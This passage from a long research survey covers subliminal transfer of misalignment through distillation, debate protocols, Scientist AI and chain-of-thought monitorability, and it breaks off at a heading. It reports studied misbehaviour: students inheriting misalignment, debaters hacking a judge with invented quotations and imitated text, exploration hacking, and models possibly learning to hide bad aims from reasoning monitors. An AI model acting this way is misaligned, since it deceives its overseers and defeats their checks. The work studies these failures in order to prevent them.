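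NVIDIA's recipes fit the theorem's assumptions to different degrees. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the student for the Super model is the checkpoint from which engineers branched the teachers, as the theorem requires. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the teachers come from the same SFT model as the student, but distillation begins only after two stages of RL. If the gap between each teacher and the student is small, the proof still applies to that gap and guarantees that the student moves towards the teacher. That direction may differ from the direction of the teacher's own training.

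It is unconfirmed whether DeepSeek V4's specialists branched from one model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes loading a separate output layer for each teacher during distillation, which is compatible with a shared origin but doesn't establish it. Branching from one model looks routine elsewhere. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) branches every specialist from the student, and *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) says that teachers are often RL branches of a single SFT checkpoint.

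Even developers who have never heard of the theorem have a practical reason to satisfy its first condition. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger and stronger model that did not come from the student's SFT checkpoint. The initial divergence rose from about 0.04 to 0.19 nats per token, and the student's score on the 2025 AIME competition fell from 51.5 to 45.6. With the 64-token loss, training collapsed around step 18 and the score ended below 1.

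They satisfy the second less clearly. A divergence of 0.04 nats per token is small, but over a 10,000-token answer it adds up to about 400 nats. Each teacher had also been trained with RL on at least 150,000 sequences, which is much more training than one small step.

### From one step to a full run

Extending the theorem to a full training run is an inference. After its first step the student is no longer at $\theta_0$, and the proof doesn't guarantee that its second step will also have a non-negative component along $d$. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that as the change in the teacher grows, the signal at first becomes clearer, but many steps of distillation can then recover a smaller share of the change.

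Kitkana and Arora tested the inference on the digit network. At each step they compared the gradient for matching the spare outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. They then removed the shared component from every update where the cosine was positive. Accuracy on digits fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. A slight but persistent bias was therefore enough to teach the student to read digits. This is good evidence that the theorem's mechanism works over many steps, and also with Adam, an optimizer the proof doesn't cover. But the network had only two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and a language model might behave differently.

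For language models, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives an account of how small biases in the teacher's text add up over many training steps and change the student. It covers SFT on the teacher's text, so it doesn't directly apply to the training recipes of 2026.

### Misaligned teachers in on-policy distillation

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested the case that matters most for current training recipes. The researchers made misaligned teachers by fine-tuning ordinary chat models on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. Each student started from its teacher's original model, before the harmful fine-tuning, and learned from the teacher on benign prompts covering 29 topics, with 1,200 samples per epoch. The students trained in three ways: SFT on the teacher's answers, distillation on those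 answers using the teacher's full next-token probabilities, and on-policy distillation using only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the original model. Students reached 58% with SFT, 67% with on-policy distillation and 72% with full distillation. Askin and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation on Qwen3-14B with another model removing misaligned student answers before each update. The filter kept 80–85% of the answers, and misalignment ended up about as high as without it. Training on the student's own text therefore offers little protection, even when another model filters that text.

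On-policy distillation produced only 24.5% misalignment when mathematics problems replaced the benign prompts, even with 7,500 samples in each pass. That is still more than three times the original rate, but it suggests that a misaligned mathematics teacher would pass on much less misalignment through prompts in its own domain than a general chat teacher would. This is consistent with the theorem, because the inputs determine the size of the squared term but not its sign.

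The teacher mainly determined which misbehaviour the student acquired. When a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring scored answers written by a model misaligned on sports summaries, the Qwen student misbehaved 52% of the time, about as often as when the teacher scored its own kind of answers. When the roles were reversed, the student misbehaved 13% of the time. Aligned teachers also repaired misaligned students almost completely, while misaligned teachers only partly corrupted aligned students. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain this difference.

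### Transfer without a shared start

The theorem explains why transfer might happen between related models, but it doesn't rule out transfer between unrelated ones. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found many cases of transfer between unrelated models. They trained students on number sequences from animal-loving teachers and compared them with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of small research models.

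| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights before pretraining, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer was far more reliable and much larger when the teacher and student shared a starting point, but it also occurred without one. One reason may be that some of the signal is cruder than the original experiments suggested. When new sequences were made by drawing each number at random, using only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers, they kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo, another family of research models.

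In on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when teacher and student shared an initialization. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this was ordinary learning from the teacher's next-token probabilities, which text filters miss. The student's text never mentioned bears, but the teacher put bear-related words among its ten likeliest next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model did. When the loss used only the top ten tokens, excluding animal names from it sharply reduced the transfer. Some transfer remained when teacher and student came from the same model, but almost none did from a 160-million-parameter teacher to a 410-million-parameter student. The theorem seems most useful for explaining this remaining transfer.

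DeepSeek V4's full-vocabulary distillation exposes the student to all of these probabilities. Xiaomi's single-token comparison gives the student less information, but Askin and colleagues found substantial transfer with that kind of loss.

### Other explanations

Several researchers argue that the effect depends on how the student is trained. Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, find that the effect is typically absent when training updates every weight, but can be strong with LoRA or explicit penalties. They suspect that such constraints favour simple changes, such as learning a general trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a vector that shifts its internal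 activity much as the teacher's trait does, and that subliminal learning occurs only under low-rank training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) finds that the effect weakens or vanishes if the system prompt changes between training and testing.

These findings are awkward for anyone who relies on the theorem, because it gives no reason for the effect to need LoRA. They don't refute the theorem, since a component can be positive but too small to notice. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M with full training and plain gradient descent, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. But Askin and colleagues' misalignment results come from LoRA, and large developers presumably update all the weights in their main distillation runs. We don't yet know how much of the 67% would remain in those runs.

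*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the signal travels through accidental connections in the weights, such as a meaningless link between owls and certain numbers. Adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened transfer, as this account predicts. It would also explain why a shared start matters, since two models with separate histories would have different accidental connections.

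None of these accounts yet predicts which traits will transfer. When Tang and colleagues moved the preference statements from the end of each training document to the start, the teachers were about as biased as before, but the students acquired much less of the bias. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that a student can pick up a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own. A developer who tests a student only for faults already found in its teachers could therefore miss others.

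Proposed defences have mixed results too. Liminal training adds a temporary penalty for departing from the original model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the method can stop a student from picking up a habit of answering in French while keeping much of its gain in mathematics. On the digit network it barely helped, lowering accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Feng and colleagues' finding that penalties can strengthen transfer is another reason for caution.

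### Several teachers at once

With several teachers, the guarantee applies to each teacher's contribution but not to their sum. Suppose teacher $k$ differs from the student by $d_k$ and handles a share $w_k$ of the tokens, and let $F_k$ be the average of $gg^{\top}$ over the tokens the student writes on that teacher's prompts. The component of the combined step along the first teacher's change is then

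$$d_1^{\top}\Delta = \alpha\Big(w_1\, d_1^{\top}F_1 d_1 + \sum_{k \ne 1} w_k\, d_1^{\top}F_k d_k\Big)$$

The first term can't be negative, but the others can. If the first teacher learned to deceive users during its coding RL, any push from its own prompts is towards everything that training changed, possibly including how it talks to people about other subjects. The safety teacher's prompts may push the student away from those changes. The net effect depends on the mix of prompts and how strongly they reveal each teacher's changes. Askin and colleagues' experiments used one teacher at a time.

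The local argument gives some reason to expect that a safety teacher can influence behaviour on coding tasks it never scores, because imitating that teacher on safety prompts should also move the student towards the way it would write code. A coding teacher's bad habits could spread to other tasks in the same way.

If one of the teachers is a frozen copy of the student, it contributes nothing at the first step, since $d_k$ is zero, and afterwards pulls the student back toward its starting point. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA retired the reasoning and agent teachers after a first stage of distillation and used the resulting model as an anchor on those tasks. Such an anchor would help preserve whatever the student had learned by then, including unwanted traits.

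Repeating the whole process gives the teachers and student a shared starting point again. Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following teachers from their distilled student, then distilled again. On a scale where 0 is the original student and 1 matches the original teachers, the average score rose from 0.937 to 0.986. The new teachers would start with any trait that the student acquired in the first round. Unless their RL removed it, the teachers and student would both have the trait, and the second round of distillation would not correct it.

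## Training schemes built to allow proofs

Developers made the distillation theorem more relevant by accident. Some theorists would rather not rely on such luck, so they design a training scheme they can prove something about, then ask developers to use it. Changes to other training methods can't make such a proof obsolete, but it helps only if somebody uses the scheme. The most developed scheme is debate, in which two models argue, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model according to the verdict. A rival proposal, Scientist AI, would train a system that makes predictions and has no goals of its own.

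### How debate extends a weak judge

Human feedback works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. For questions where they can't, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models take turns making short statements, and a person then judge which gave the most true and useful information. The models learn by self-play, and one model's gain is the other's loss. According to Quanta Magazine, language models were then too weak to try this, so the paper relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment.

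*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the first model traces through the function to defend it. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. The judge now has to check only which version the company runs.

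The 2018 paper makes this precise with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who works alone can settle questions whose answers have short proofs (the class NP). If the same judge watches two perfect debaters, the judge can settle every question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it took (PSPACE).

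Debate helps because it follows one path through an argument instead of checking all of it. Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those on ten more, and so on for ten levels. The full argument ends in ten billion small claims. If the top claim is false, at least one subclaim under it is false, and a perfect opponent can point to it. After ten such choices, the debate reaches one small false claim, which is the only one the judge has to check.

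### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters are imperfect, and a dishonest one can exploit this. In experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, debaters made arguments that both sides knew contained a mistake, but neither side could find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows Bob that the number has factors, but it doesn't find them, and nobody knows a fast way to. Alice divides the candidates up to the number's square root into ten ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of her ten statements is false, and Bob can only guess which. She then splits the range he picks into ten more. If this goes on for ten rounds, Bob's guesses will lead to the false statement about once in ten billion debates. Alice doesn't need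 to know the factor either, so the trick takes her little computation, and training would reward it.

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem with a protocol that doesn't use recursion. An honest debater can win efficiently but has to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. The programmer in the earlier example would have to document why every piece of the code works, which removes most of debate's appeal.

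### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the recursion, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true, instead of finding the false step.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims that together settle it.
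3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The software draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it would make the current claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that as the current claim.
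6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates.

The rounds count down from $d$ to 0. If $p_k$ is Bob's earlier probability for the claim in round $k$, $m_k$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether the drawn combination makes it true, and $a_k$ is Alice's call (1 for too low, −1 for too high, 0 for about right), her reward is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\,(m_k - p_k)$$

and Bob gets $-r_k$. The number $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is, and dividing by its powers makes later rounds count for more. Alice also gets $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

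In the prime example, Bob can now say that the number is certainly not prime, that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that each range is equally likely to be the one. Each of Alice's statements then has a probability of 0.9. These estimates are consistent, so she can't catch him in a contradiction. If she picks a statement and says 0.9 is too low, then before weighting she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain is zero.

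The main theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she has a strategy that earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy of Alice's, some Bob with only moderately more computing power holds her average reward to

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{P(\text{Alice answers correctly})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ shrinks as Bob gets more computation. An Alice who is right 60% of the time therefore earns little more than 60% of what honesty would guarantee her.

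Stability means that small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. It requires that if each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires flipping a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps has a $\rho$ of 100, because if each step has a 1% chance of error, in the worst case some step is always wrong. Correct but unstable arguments lose the debate, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof-checking program such as Lean.

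The conditions are demanding. Another theorem shows that when Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds nearly as well as he can, her best strategy answers more than $1 - 5\epsilon$ of questions correctly. This requires each of the two conditions on Alice's arguments to fail on at most a share $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, a guarantee of 95% allows each condition to fail on at most one question in 25,600. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. An argument usually becomes stable by resting on many overlapping pieces of evidence, and each extra piece multiplies that factor by eight.

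The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because every step needs the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training would find him. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about the KL penalty similarly shows that bad policies exist, without showing that training would find them.

An earlier preprint also had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the present authors found and fixed it, and the revised paper is dated July 2026. Leading training recipes had changed since the protocol first appeared, but the fix didn't have to account for that.

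### What has to be true of the training run

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a slightly superhuman research agent that works inside an AI company and might sabotage the research it is given. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

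The argument needs four claims to be true: training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play, the agent at that point gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases, that fraction stays small after deployment, and the setting can tolerate that many errors. The table compares the main requirements with the open training recipes of 2025 and 2026.

| Requirement | Leading published recipes |
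|---|---|
| A debate game supplies the reward | Not met; checkers, graders and teachers do |
| No well-rewarded strategy is left untried | Not shown for any recipe |
| The judge has no large systematic errors | Model graders are common again, but without a proven limit on their errors |
| Training continues on the answers given in deployment | Not met for open-weight models, which users run themselves |
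| A few wrong answers can't do great harm | Depends on where people use the model |

Buhl and colleagues call the second requirement a major gap. In what they call exploration hacking, a model might know a winning counterargument but never use it, so training never reinforces it. Dropping the KL penalty to encourage exploration doesn't help with a model that holds back on purpose. There are two early proposals for detecting this. One is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Another is to use singular learning theory to look for training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward.

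The third requirement may be just as hard to meet. The judge's random mistakes average out over many debates, but a shared human bias doesn't. The judge in the sketch is also a model that simulates people, since people can't read every debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) casts doubt on whether a model can do this. If its finding holds up, the simulation would have to copy how people change their minds as well as what they conclude. A judge of small claims also sees only one branch of an argument, so it can miss a word that is used in a different sense in another branch. Some correct judgments, such as a good researcher's sense of which project will work, may be impossible to defend step by step.

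Continued training is meant to handle new situations. Every answer in deployment goes through a debate, and the developers retrain at short intervals on the results. With a perfect reward, the total shortfall compared with an aligned system would grow only with the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions would produce ten times the shortfall. This approach fails where a single decision can be catastrophic, so the sketch confines the agent to a sealed data centre.

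The training recipes of 2026 raise another problem, which the sketch doesn't discuss. If a developer used debate to train one of ten teachers and then distilled them all into a student, the theorem would cover that teacher but not the student, which never played the debate game and was rewarded for resembling its teachers.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument along these lines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for tending to justify a system after it exists, while older safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most alignment safety cases, because the sketch begins with how to train the system.

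### Debate training in practice

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave the first evidence that training models to win debates makes a judge more accurate. Its debaters argued about stories that the judge couldn't read, and they learned through a variant of DPO. Two years later researchers trained debaters with reinforcement learning, so debate has stayed in use through a change of training algorithm, though only in experiments.

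The largest test so far is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training and solved about 67% of the problems itself. In the baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who saw the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge voted eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, while Bob got the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

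In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert text that imitated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of her solutions did so. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the judge kept distinguishing right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Debate's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for RLVR with the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and RLVR. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop the baseline run.

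Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. Without a word limit he wrote at great length, and the judge sided with him on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but made his critiques too short to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made her nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge, though she too used capital letters and accusations. Bob also learned slowly when the researchers rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, even though he could learn to recognise correct solutions.

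Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using an easier dataset and cutting the model's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but that the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. It is hard to tell which result is more typical, because the two experiments used different models, datasets and training.

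Experiments without training help explain the mixed record. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found significant gains over a single adviser for three of five model pairings. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, researchers drew up to 20 answers to each of ten coding questions and kept the one most likely to persuade the judge. Drawing more answers raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, until they added a critic. The extra gains from optimising the critic as well were not statistically significant.

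None of these experiments tests the theorem. In the DeepMind game, Bob gives no probabilities, nobody splits claims into subclaims, and both players share one set of weights and are trained at the same time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead recommend several updates to Bob for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. Mathematics is also their main example of a subject whose arguments may be unstable. The results support the hope that a critic can protect a weak judge during RL, but the proof does not yet add to that support.

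### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed Scientist AI with colleagues in early 2025 and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues presented the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They argue that current methods give models unintended goals in two ways. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, including their drives, and methods such as RLHF reward the model for its effect on whoever evaluates it. Bengio and colleagues want a system that doesn't imitate a character at all, whereas Marks and colleagues want to give the imitated character good intentions.

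Their scheme changes the data first. Software rewrites most text as a record of who said what, so "this supplement cures colds" becomes "this website claimed, on this date, that the supplement cures colds". Only things such as direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts. The system then learns to give a probability $Q(y \mid x)$ that a statement $y$ is true in context $x$. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

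$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $P_0$ is a prior and $D_n$ is the rewritten dataset of $n$ examples. The training loss measures the distance from this target.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the records. For every claim someone made, it must include the possibility that the claim is true. If ten websites praise the supplement, it may work, or they may all have copied one advertisement. Weighing such explanations is supposed to teach the predictor to estimate what is true, whereas an ordinary language model learns what people tend to write.

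The strictest rule, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, is that no training signal may depend on what happens in the world after somebody uses a prediction. Developers couldn't choose between two saved versions of a model by comparing how they performed after release. They could use those outcomes only as data for a later training run. It excludes the reinforcement learning on agent tasks that is central to recent training recipes. A developer also couldn't combine the rule with debate in one model, because debate rewards a model for persuading a judge, and its safety case requires continued training on answers the model gives during deployment.

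When an application needs to act, ordinary code proposes the actions. The predictor estimates how likely each one is to cause a specified harm, and the code blocks any action whose estimated probability is above a threshold.

### The claimed guarantee

The main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that, after $t$ steps, training has produced a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would lead to the specified harm too often even with the blocking rule in place.

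$$\nu_t\{Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when randomly initialised predictors are sorted into bands of similar loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a trillion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a thousand, the risk is at most one in a billion. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a hundred billion, the limit would be 10%.

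Bengio and colleagues argue that the first number is tiny because serious harm takes coordination. A predictor would have to underestimate danger on many separate questions, each time in the way a harmful plan required. If the plan needed 20 independent errors, each with a 10% chance, the probability would be $10^{-20}$. But errors in a trained network are seldom independent, and one mistaken belief could cause several, so the real probability might be far higher. Bengio and colleagues expect the second number to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

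Nobody has measured either number for a large network, and the bound follows from them by simple algebra. Turner's objection to counting arguments would apply only to the first number. The second represents the effect of training, which such arguments leave out. Naming that effect at least lets researchers debate it and perhaps estimate it.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they leave a lot out. The guarantee is relative to what the available evidence supports, so the predictor can still miss a hazard that its data don't reveal. It doesn't cover people who misuse honest predictions, hostile inputs, or agents that developers build around the predictor. It also doesn't assume that everything the network represents internally can be put into words. They specify what the software that rewrites the data must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced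 that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. A working Scientist AI that anyone could compare with a leading model therefore still seems some way off.

### Whether developers would use them

The obvious objection to both schemes is that a company with a working recipe won't rebuild it, or accept a weaker product, to get a theorem. DeepMind's experiment gives some idea of the drawbacks of debate. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and used about half of each batch for the critic. Separate networks for the two players would have doubled the memory needed. Debate still scored 2.6 points below training with a checker.

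Kenton and colleagues reply that this is the wrong comparison, because developers should use a checker where one exists. Debate is for tasks without one, such as summarising long documents or open-ended research, where the alternative is a model judge that the trained model learns to fool. That is a good answer if the mathematics results carry over to such tasks, which the team hasn't yet shown. Adopting debate may also be a smaller change than it sounds, because Xiaomi and DeepSeek already use language models as graders, and adding a critic would alter only one stage of the recipe. Even so, debate would be a greater burden on developers than the small restrictions that some have placed on existing recipes.

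Scientist AI requires much bigger changes, since developers would have to change the data and give up most of the reinforcement learning that made recent models good agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that developers wouldn't have to trade safety for accuracy, because both come from the same constraints. This is a prediction, since no such system has been trained. More practically, they suggest that companies could keep their agents and add the predictor as a guard, a use SiliconANGLE (2025) described when LawZero launched.

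*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) disputes that plan. It proves limits on how well a filter can block harmful prompts to a more powerful model, and applies them to Scientist AI. If the guard is weaker than the agent, some harmful prompts will get through. If it is equally capable, the paper questions the need to run the untrusted agent at all. One answer is to make the guard one part of a larger system with partly independent controls, as *AI Safety* (2026) describes. But then the system's safety depends on parts that the theorem doesn't cover, including an agent trained in the usual way.

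There is little evidence that AI companies have adopted debate. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes Anthropic's tests of debate with a trained judge and self-play, and DeepMind has now trained a capable model with debate. Neither company is known to have used it to train a released product.

Funding has grown faster. The UK AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic would supply computing power. The institute later announced the first 60 grants and put total support at £27 million. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications and lists Scientist AI among the funded projects, and Granted AI reports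 that OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. According to both pages, which come from a grants-news site, a second round was expected in summer 2026. The institute's own page, *The Alignment Project*, says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. It has since received a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025) and computing resources from NVIDIA. The starting budget would have paid for about eleven RL runs like the one for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model, with nothing left for salaries or pretraining.

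## Small training restrictions that developers have tried

A developer can change a single feature of its existing training recipe so that one claim about the finished model becomes easier to defend. For example, it can stop graders from reading the model's written reasoning during RL. It can use inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training prompt permitting a behaviour that the developer expects the reward to encourage by mistake. Or it can use MONA, a Google DeepMind method that stops RL from rewarding an action for what happens several steps later. These changes are easier to adopt than Debate or Scientist AI, which would require developers to rebuild much of a working recipe. But because they leave the rest of the recipe alone, another training stage can undo them.

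### Reasoning that graders don't read

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. Suppose it receives a prompt $x$, writes reasoning $c$ and then gives an answer $a$. If graders see only the prompt and the answer, the RL update is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c, a \mid x)\right]$$

Training still changes the reasoning, because chains of thought that lead to well-rewarded answers become more likely. But two chains of thought that end in the same answer get the same reward, even if one contains the words "Let's hack". Training therefore doesn't directly penalize such words, and a monitor that reads the reasoning may catch an intention that the answer doesn't reveal.

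*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for protecting models' written reasoning as a source of evidence. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta contributed to the paper. It gives two reasons why this reasoning might reveal a model's intentions. The first is that hard tasks require the model to write out its reasoning. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers and can return to the lower layers only as written text. If a model has 60 layers and a plan takes 600 steps in sequence, one per layer, the model has to write at least nine tokens before it finishes. People can probably read those tokens, because the model was pretrained on human text. The second reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though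 this habit is less dependable.

The paper asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during a run, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. The paper did not ask for a ban on grading reasoning. It predicted that such grading would make reasoning less faithful, but said it might also teach models to reason more safely. It allowed that a developer might accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain in alignment.

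They also warned that hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't remove all training pressure on it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good can change the reasoning too. If people see the reasoning when they rate answers, it can also affect their ratings, and through them a reward model that isn't shown the reasoning.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

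Two developers have broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed the errors itself, and its risk report for Mythos doesn't rely much on readable reasoning.

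Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic could have noticed the larger error in a few person-hours and set up a fairly reliable check in a couple of person-weeks. One audit is to look at exactly what the reward function receives in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 look clean is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. If an error affects only one episode in 10,000, the same audit has about a 99% chance of missing it. To catch such rare errors, engineers can alter the reasoning in many episodes, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes.

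The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect graded reasoning, ran it on past training, and found some. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's staff argued that this probably did little harm, because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. They also reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability score unaffected, but they did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

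The reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern comes from the size of modern training runs. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time. If the run used ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed, 1% of 1.5% of it is 1.5 billion tokens. That might be more RL than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly training degrades monitorability. OpenAI's experiments mostly used more affected samples than the released models had, and found no substantial change in the properties they measured. However, they did not measure how often a model mentions bad aims that it rarely mentions anyway. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to suppress such mentions.

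### OpenAI's guideline and GPT-6 Astra

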